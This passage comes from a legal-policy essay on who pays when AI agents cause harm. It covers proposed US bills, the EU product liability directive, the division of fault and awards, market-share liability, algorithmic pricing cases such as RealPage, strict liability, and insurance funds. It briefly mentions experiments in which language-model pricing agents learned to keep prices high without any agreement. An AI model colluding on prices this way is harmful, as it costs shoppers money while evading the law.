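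In late September, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law. According to 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would make an operator criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. A test based on reasonable safeguards and what a company should have known is closer to negligence than to the "reckless" design Hawley spoke of.

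The Hawley–Murphy bill is still a proposal. Roll Call described it on October 1 as still to come, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote the same day that the senators had introduced it. The bill would not help with the warehouse ad, since nobody hacked anything. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

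### The EU's new product liability rules

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and the older rules still apply to earlier products. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if it was developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

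The directive takes effect through each member state's legislation, which is due by December 9, 2026. A claimant sues under that national law, so she should first check that it is in force. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures each state has reported. If her country is late, she generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

The claimant does not have to prove carelessness. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive helps her in several ways:

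- Disclosure. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets.
- Presumed defect. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
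- Presumed causation. Once she has shown a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- Complex cases. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both were likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Once the AI Act's postponed requirements for high-risk systems apply, breaching them will also support a presumption of defect.

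If the dental patient's case arose in the EU, she could ask the assistant's maker for the logs. She might then persuade the court it was at least likely that the assistant had failed to check her phone number before passing the task on. The directive would not make the clinic liable merely for using the assistant, but a company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its maker.

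The directive also deals with connected products better than American law does. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it considers the foreseeable effects of other products likely to be used with it and of the product's ability to keep learning. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the finished product's maker authorized or consented to the connection. When an assistant picks a booking agent by itself, lawyers will probably argue about whether the assistant's maker consented to that particular choice or only to letting the assistant choose.

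If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can hold each of them responsible for all of it. A company's liability also stays the same even if an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.

These advantages don't extend to most market harms. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. According to its introductory text, pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it. The women who missed the warehouse job could not use it, nor could a shopper who overpaid because pricing agents kept prices high. They would need national discrimination law, competition law or another claim.

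A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped some of them by making fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. Because it applied to whatever damage national law already recognized, it could have covered discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

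### Google's AI summaries in Germany

National courts can still hold companies liable under other laws. According to Schneier, a German court ruled in June 2026 that Google was liable for the AI-written summaries above its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities."

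Several parties contribute to such a summary, because Google's model draws on what other websites have published. The court treated the result as Google's own statement, so the person harmed did not have to work out which website or which part of the model caused the error. This makes sense for a summary, because Google decides to write and display it. The argument is weaker for an ad auction, where the platform chooses the formula but advertisers choose the bids. It is uncertain whether higher courts would agree with the ruling.

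### Dividing a $300,000 award

Suppose the women sue over the warehouse ad, and a court awards them $300,000. The court assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 50% to the agency and 30% to the platform. Discrimination statutes have their own remedies and do not always divide awards by fault, so the example assumes a claim for which the award is divided this way. The rivals pay nothing because the percentages measure fault, not causal contribution.

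Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share: $60,000 for the developer, $150,000 for the agency and $90,000 for the platform. Under joint and several liability, the women can collect the full $300,000 from any one of them. If the platform pays it all, it can then seek contribution, meaning repayment of the others' shares. After recovering both shares, it bears only its own $90,000.

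While everyone can pay, the two rules lead to the same final result. They differ when the agency is insolvent and pays nothing. Some states then reallocate its share among the other defendants in proportion to their fault. The developer and the platform have 20% and 30%, so they divide the award 2 to 3:

developer: $300,000 × 20/50 = $120,000

platform: $300,000 × 30/50 = $180,000

| Rule | Women receive | Developer bears | Agency bears | Platform bears |
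|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone solvent, either rule | $300,000 | $60,000 | $150,000 | $90,000 |
| Agency insolvent, several liability | $150,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $90,000 |
| Agency insolvent, joint and several, share reallocated | $300,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $180,000 |
| Agency insolvent, joint and several, no reallocation, platform pays first | $300,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $240,000 |

The last row assumes that the platform can recover no more than the developer's own share. If the women had collected from the developer first, the developer would have borne $210,000 and the platform $90,000. Reallocation prevents the result from depending on whom the women pursued.

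Several liability puts the risk of a defendant's insolvency on injured people, even if they did nothing wrong. Joint and several liability puts that risk on the other companies at fault, but it can make a company with 20% of the fault pay far more than 20% of the loss. Injured people therefore have a reason to sue a wealthy defendant with even a small share of the fault, which in AI cases will often be the developer or the platform.

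American states use different rules, and many combine them. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as wages, but only severally liable for non-economic ones, such as distress. If the award were $200,000 for economic losses and $100,000 for non-economic ones, and the agency were insolvent, the women could collect all of the first amount but only half of the second, for a total of $250,000.

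Unidentified agents create a similar problem. In many states that use several liability, a jury may assign fault to someone who is not in court. If the jury assigned 25% of the fault to the owner of an agent that nobody could trace, the women would lose $75,000, even if every identified company were solvent. Poor logs would then save the identified companies money, which is a good reason to make the company that failed to keep adequate logs pay the missing share.

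A settlement also changes what the other defendants owe. Suppose everyone is solvent and the platform settles before trial for $50,000. Some courts reduce what the other defendants owe by the amount the platform paid, to $250,000. Other courts reduce it by the platform's share of fault, to $210,000, and the women lose $40,000 because they settled for less than that share.

### How contracts move the money

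Companies can agree among themselves who will finally pay an award, but this does not reduce what the women can collect, because the women never signed the agreement.

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another party. Suppose everyone is solvent and the agency has promised to cover any claim against the developer that arises from the agency's use of the model. The developer pays the women its $60,000 share and the agency reimburses it, so the agency bears $210,000 in total and the developer bears nothing. If the agency is insolvent, the promise is worthless, and reallocation raises the developer's share to $120,000. A careful developer will therefore also require the agency to carry insurance.

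A liability cap limits what one party can recover from another. Suppose the developer's contract caps its liability to the agency at $25,000, and the women collect the full $300,000 from the agency. If a court reads the cap as covering this kind of repayment, the agency recovers $90,000 from the platform but only $25,000 from the developer, so it bears $185,000 instead of $150,000.

Small deployers rarely have the bargaining power to change a large supplier's standard terms, so contracts may push losses toward the party least able to pay them. The EU directive limits this by preventing contracts from reducing a company's liability to the injured person, and by allowing a manufacturer to agree not to seek repayment from a small or very small company that supplied it with defective software.

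When agents choose one another at run time, there may be no negotiated contract. The dental assistant's maker may never have heard of the messaging company, so it has no indemnity or cap to rely on and must bear whatever share of the loss the court assigns to it. While completing a task, an agent might also accept another company's online terms that include a promise to cover that company's losses. A deployer can guard against this by allowing its agent to deal only with approved services whose terms a person has read.

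## When shares cannot be separated or no party was at fault

Fault-based claims fail in two situations. Sometimes a party did wrong but nobody can prove which one, as when the dental patient's message goes astray and nobody kept the logs. In other cases every party acted lawfully but people still lost money, as when shoppers overpay because several sellers' pricing programs have each learned to keep prices high. Courts have partial answers for lost evidence, but the main remedies for lawful harm would require new legislation.

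### When the evidence cannot show who did it

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns in their companion's direction, and a pellet hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. Each man was only 50% likely to have fired it, and a claimant ordinarily has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. The California Supreme Court therefore reversed the burden of proof, a rule lawyers call alternative liability. Each hunter had to show that the pellet was not his, and since neither could, both were liable for the whole loss.

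The dental case could fit this rule if the booking company and the messaging company both failed to check that phone numbers were current, either failure could have misdirected the message, and the logs were gone. The patient could sue both, and each would have to prove that its failure did not cause the harm. If only one company was careless, the rule does not apply, because it would make a careful company pay for a stranger's mistake. The same court had been more generous to the patient in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), who woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. It let him call on everyone who had been in charge of him to explain what happened. That approach would suit cases in which AI companies hold the only records, although courts have rarely extended it beyond medicine.

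*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved many more companies that might have caused the harm. About 200 had sold DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, and some daughters of women who took it developed cancer decades later. By then they could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. Alternative liability did not fit well because the company responsible might not be among the defendants. The California Supreme Court instead made each defendant liable for the same share of the award as it had of the DES market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills the mother took. The claimant had to sue companies that together held a substantial share of that market.

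Suppose a woman wins $1 million, and the three companies she sued had 40%, 30% and 20% of the market. They owe her $400,000, $300,000 and $200,000, and she does not recover the remaining $100,000. The largest company probably did not make the pills her mother took. But if 1,000 women each win $1 million, its pills injured about 400 of them, causing $400 million in losses. Under the rule it pays $400,000 to each of the 1,000 women, which also comes to $400 million.

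### Are AI suppliers interchangeable?

Dividing damages by market share works only if every company's product is equally dangerous. DES makers all used the same chemical formula, but AI models differ in how often they fail. Suppose two booking agents each have half the market. One sends 1 message in 1,000 to the wrong number, and the other sends 4. The first agent causes 20% of the misdirected messages, but its maker would pay 50% of every award. The maker would also have less reason to improve the agent, since a safer product would not reduce its share of the damages.

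A court could correct for this by weighting each company's market share, s, by its product's failure rate, r:

share of company i = sᵢrᵢ / Σ sⱼrⱼ

With the figures above, the better company pays 20% and the other 80%. Failure rates are easier to measure for software than for a drug, because an expert can rerun the old version on thousands of test messages if its maker kept a copy. Without such figures, a court would probably refuse to apply market-share liability to AI suppliers. Pennsylvania's highest court refused to apply it to makers of lead pigment in 1997, partly because their products were not equally harmful.

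Copies of an open model, which anyone can download and run, are interchangeable. But if the defect is in the model itself, the victim usually knows who built it and does not need to rely on market shares. The *Sindell* rule would be useful mainly where the developer is anonymous or out of reach and the victim cannot tell which of several hosting companies ran the copy that harmed her.

Both rules also impose liability only for wrongdoing. The hunters were careless, and the women accused the drug companies of selling DES without adequate tests or warnings.

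### Why antitrust law requires an agreement

Pricing software is the clearest case of harm that may involve no wrongdoing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but not high prices themselves. A gas station owner who matches the price posted across the road has not made an agreement, and courts have long held that this is lawful by itself, even if both stations end up charging more.

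One practical reason is that a judge can order competitors to stop exchanging price lists, but can hardly order a gas station owner to ignore a rival's posted price. Sellers also learn that they need to cut their prices by watching rivals. This reasoning is somewhat weaker for software, because a judge could order a company to remove a rule that punishes rivals for undercutting, and an expert could test whether the new version still punished them. But someone would first have to decide which responses to a rival's price are legitimate, and the Sherman Act doesn't specify them.

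### RealPage

The Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, shows how prosecutors can find agreements behind an algorithm. The department sued in August 2024 and later added six landlords as defendants. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases and renewal offers, to recommend rents. The complaint alleged that the landlords and RealPage had agreed to share this data and, by agreeing to use the software as designed, to align their pricing. Rules called "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents. Because people had signed the contracts, the department did not have to show that the algorithm had entered into an agreement.

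In November 2025 the two sides proposed a settlement with these main terms:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may not use competing landlords' nonpublic data, with limited exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases.
- RealPage may not stop a landlord from rejecting a recommendation, and each landlord must set its own conditions for accepting one automatically.
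- Any limit on rent increases must match the limit on decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of up to 18 months.

RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, Rico (2025) reported, so the settlement changes future rents but does not compensate anyone for past ones. The court approved it in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), though the summary under that headline calls the approval preliminary. Fowler's *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (2026) reported that the judge had approved a settlement with the landlord Greystar in March. The court had entered a judgment against a second landlord, LivCor, by July, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026).

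The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual." That seems too dismissive of the settlement's data limits, which remove the input the Justice Department considered most harmful. But the settlement binds only RealPage, and it still allows many landlords to take advice from one company's software.

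### Gibson v. Cendyn and California's AB 325

In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court considered software that did not pool confidential data. Guests at Las Vegas hotels alleged that the hotels had raised room prices by using the same company's pricing tools. On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another and argued that the separate license contracts, taken together, restrained trade. The court rejected this argument because each hotel had bought a tool to help it set its own prices and was free to ignore the recommendations. The ruling binds federal trial courts in California and eight other western states unless the Supreme Court or a larger panel of the same court revisits the question.

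California has gone further with AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. The definition is not limited to confidential data, so it could include a tool that reads only public prices. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's recommendation, whether or not there was an agreement. Lawsuits under the state's antitrust act also become easier to begin, because the complaint need not rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. The claimant still has to prove her case, and courts will have to decide what counts as coercion.

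Here is how these rules would probably apply to four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Competitors feed confidential data into one company's software | Open to challenge as an agreement, as in the RealPage case |
| Competitors separately license the same software, which does not pool their data | Lawful under *Gibson*, unless other evidence shows an agreement |
| A software company forces its customers to adopt recommended prices | Illegal in California if the tool uses competitors' data |
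| Each seller's own program reads public prices and learns to keep its own price high | Outside all of these rules |

The last row describes the collusion experiments covered earlier. In one of them, two language-model agents charged an average of 22 cents above the competitive price. Over a million sales, shoppers would pay an extra $220,000, with no agreement for a court to find. If both sellers used the same developer's model, it might count as a common pricing algorithm in California, but someone would still have to prove agreement or coercion. The Federal Trade Commission can challenge "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. But when it tried this against makers of gasoline additives, an appeals court ruled in 1984 that similar pricing practices were not enough by themselves.

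### Strict liability for developers

The best-known remedy that needs no proof of fault makes the developer pay for harm its AI causes, however careful the developer was. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, described earlier, takes this approach. She released it as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

The argument for strict liability is that negligence law leaves victims to bear some costs. Suppose a product provides $1 million a year in total benefits but causes $2 million a year in harm even after every reasonable precaution. A developer who takes those precautions can keep selling it under negligence law, but under strict liability would have to find a safer design or withdraw it. Victims would also no longer have to prove what happened inside a laboratory, a burden that the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks,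 calls impossible.

Existing law offers a narrow way to assign liability when no party was at fault. In Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), the law professor Deven Desai points to the rule for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The rule goes back to an 1868 English ruling that someone who keeps a thing likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage. Desai thinks this could cover a company that loses control of an AI system it meant to keep isolated. But the rule excludes activities in common use, so it seems not to cover ordinary chatbots and bidding agents.

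Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for legal changes that would also address catastrophic risk. Ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster so large that the company would go bankrupt before paying for most of it. He proposed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that courts add punitive damages to smaller cases to account for the losses a company could not pay. Suppose a weakness in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, of which the company and its insurers could pay $100 billion. The unpaid $900 billion amounts to an expected loss of $90 million a year. If the same weakness leads to nine smaller lawsuits a year, adding $10 million to each award would charge the company for the whole risk.

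Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that state courts have the power to award them for uninsurable risks even in strict liability cases, but accepts that one might question whether calculating the award is practical. This doubt is serious because the award depends on the chance of disaster. If the true chance were 1 in a million, the extra award should be $100,000 instead of $10 million, and nobody can estimate such probabilities that closely.

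Opponents also warn that over-deterrence would drive useful products off the market. Suppose a medical model causes $2 million of harm and provides $5 million of benefit, but only $1 million of that benefit goes to its developer and customers. The developer would withdraw it, and society would lose $3 million. The usual reply is that developers can raise prices to cover the harm, which works when customers receive most of the benefit, as they do with bidding software. Customers of the medical model receive too little of the benefit to pay such a price, so a subsidy or a cap on liability may be justified.

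A single claim could ruin a small developer. The Future of Life Institute's model bill addresses this by covering only catastrophic harm by the largest developers. It exempts startups, deployers and users, and voids contracts that pass the liability on to them. The bill would do nothing for ordinary losses, including lost job opportunities and high prices.

### Liability for whoever runs the model

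The online post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, written after the Hugging Face attack, proposes treating an AI's actions as those of whoever runs it. If Google ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own machines, Google would be responsible for what Kimi did. If Anthropic ran Claude on hardware rented from Google, Anthropic would be responsible.

This would give companies a reason to choose safe models and monitor them, and it would apply to open models whose developers no longer control them. One reader of the post noted that it would also remove a reason to avoid testing, as would strict liability for developers. Under negligence law, a company that tests its model and finds a danger has created evidence against itself, which is not a concern if it must pay whether or not it was at fault.

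The post's plan to include criminal liability drew the most criticism. One reader objected that a dog's owner may have to pay a bite victim's medical bills but does not face prosecution as if he had bitten the victim himself. The post's author replied that an AI is more like an employee than a dog, but another reader pointed out that prosecutors rarely charge a company over one ordinary employee's misconduct. Limiting the rule to civil claims would keep most of its benefit.

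A company could avoid paying for harm by placing its AI in a subsidiary with almost no money. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does with drivers who could not otherwise pay for a crash. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge can fairly be made to bear all the risks of AI. The AI LEAD Act, the bill that would classify AI systems as products, offers a compromise by letting deployers ask to leave a case if the developer is available and able to pay, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

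### Treating a group of agents as a firm

When several companies' agents work on one task, the law could treat them as a single business. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) write that agents can form groups much as people form corporations, and that these groups may do things no member could do alone. In their example, one agent assigns parts of a financial report to others that search for news, extract figures and analyze trends.

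They do not propose a liability rule, but one could follow from this comparison. The owners of the agents could pay into a common pool, and a victim could claim against it without showing which agent went wrong. The dental patient would then need to prove only that the chain of agents had lost her message. Each owner would have a reason to check its partners, since it would help pay for their mistakes.

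It would often be unclear who belongs to the group. An agent that answers one question for a stranger's agent shouldn't become a partner in everything the stranger does. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish groups, whose members act together toward a goal, from markets, whose participants pursue their own goals and affect one another through prices. Liability could therefore be limited to cases where agents share a task or have a lasting arrangement to exchange work, either of which the handoff logs would show. Where agents choose one another during a task, the pool would have to exist beforehand, perhaps as a condition of joining the network that connects them.

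### Duties on the market operator

A legislature could also require the market operator to prevent certain outcomes, whoever causes them. Meta's agreement to keep the audience for housing ads within set limits worked this way. Tomašev and colleagues make the design of the market the first of four layers of protection, ahead of safeguards on individual agents. Their proposals include isolating agent markets from real financial systems and having people check agents' outputs before they take effect outside those markets.

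The operator would pay at first and could recover some of the cost through its fees. It can also change the rules for everyone. For instance, if sellers' programs kept prices high on a shopping site, the site could show sellers to more customers whenever they cut their prices, so that undercutting became profitable.

However, the operator may not want to, because a site that takes a percentage of each sale can earn more when prices are high. The duty would therefore need measurable targets and an outside auditor. It should apply only to markets above a certain size, so that new ones can afford to open. Large platforms may also overreact, for example by rejecting honest advertisers to be safe. The same audit could count wrongful rejections against them.

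A weaker version would require only reasonable steps. According to Steptoe (2026), the SCAM Act, a bill before Congress, would forbid platforms to show fraudulent paid ads if they had not taken such steps to keep them out. That would help with Meta's scam ads, but it would make liability depend on fault again, so a platform that had done everything reasonable would owe nothing for the remaining harm.

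### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance makes strict liability affordable by spreading its cost. It can also improve behavior, since an insurer may charge less to a company that keeps good logs. But insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, a company that drafts many of the industry's forms. A deployer's ordinary policy may therefore not cover a claim involving generative AI.

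Their caution has a mathematical basis. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss this year. If the losses are independent, the insurer will probably pay about $10 million and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If the companies all use the same model, and it has a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once, the expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer pays either nothing or $1 billion. It cannot offer cheap coverage for that risk without a very large reserve.

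When American insurers stopped covering terrorism after September 11, 2001, Congress agreed in 2002 to share the largest losses. A similar arrangement could keep AI insurance available, though taxpayers would carry part of the industry's risk. Insurers could also limit how much of their business depends on any one AI model.

A compensation fund pays injured people without requiring a defendant. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. People with qualifying injuries can collect without showing that the manufacturer did anything wrong. A fund for AI harms could charge developers, deployers or every transaction in a market. But a company that pays the same levy whatever it does has little reason to be careful. The fund could charge more to companies whose systems produce more claims, and could sue those that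 were at fault to recover its payments. Setting the higher charges would again require attribution, but only of average rates across many claims, which is easier than finding the cause of each one.

### The rivals' share of the warehouse harm

Suppose the women's losses from the warehouse ad come to $300,000, or $10,000 for each point of shortfall, and no court finds anyone at fault. The rivals' Shapley share of 13.67 points is worth about $136,700. The remedies would treat it very differently:

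| Remedy | What happens to the rivals' $136,700 |
|---|---|
| Alternative or market-share liability | Nobody pays, because the rivals did nothing wrong |
| Strict liability for the click model's developer, for its own share only | Nobody pays; the developer owes $66,700 for its model |
| Strict liability for every developer involved | The developers of the rivals' bidding software pay |
| Liability for whoever runs the model | Nobody pays, because a shoe seller may lawfully outbid an employer |
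| Treating a group of agents as a firm | Nobody pays, because the rivals' agents share no task with the agency's |
| A duty on the platform to correct delivery | Most of the harm never happens |
| A compensation fund | All advertisers pay a little through a levy |

If the click model's developer were jointly liable for the whole loss, it would have to cover the rivals' share, although it had no influence over their bids. Charging the developers of the rivals' software would be no better, because they would raise their prices or program their agents to bid less for women. A shoe seller that had only competed for customers would then have to pay more to reach them or lose some of them.

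The platform's $400 correction would leave 4 points of shortfall, or $40,000 of harm. If the platform shows a billion ads in the period the fund covers, a levy of 4 cents per thousand views would pay for that harm. Shoe sellers would contribute in proportion to the views they buy. Without the correction, the levy would have to be 30 cents.

Even then, the fund would struggle to find the right women to pay, because those who never saw the ad don't know they missed it. It could instead spend the money showing more job ads to women. That would not compensate the women who lost a chance at the warehouse job, but it would reach many others in the same position without requiring anyone to prove she would have applied.
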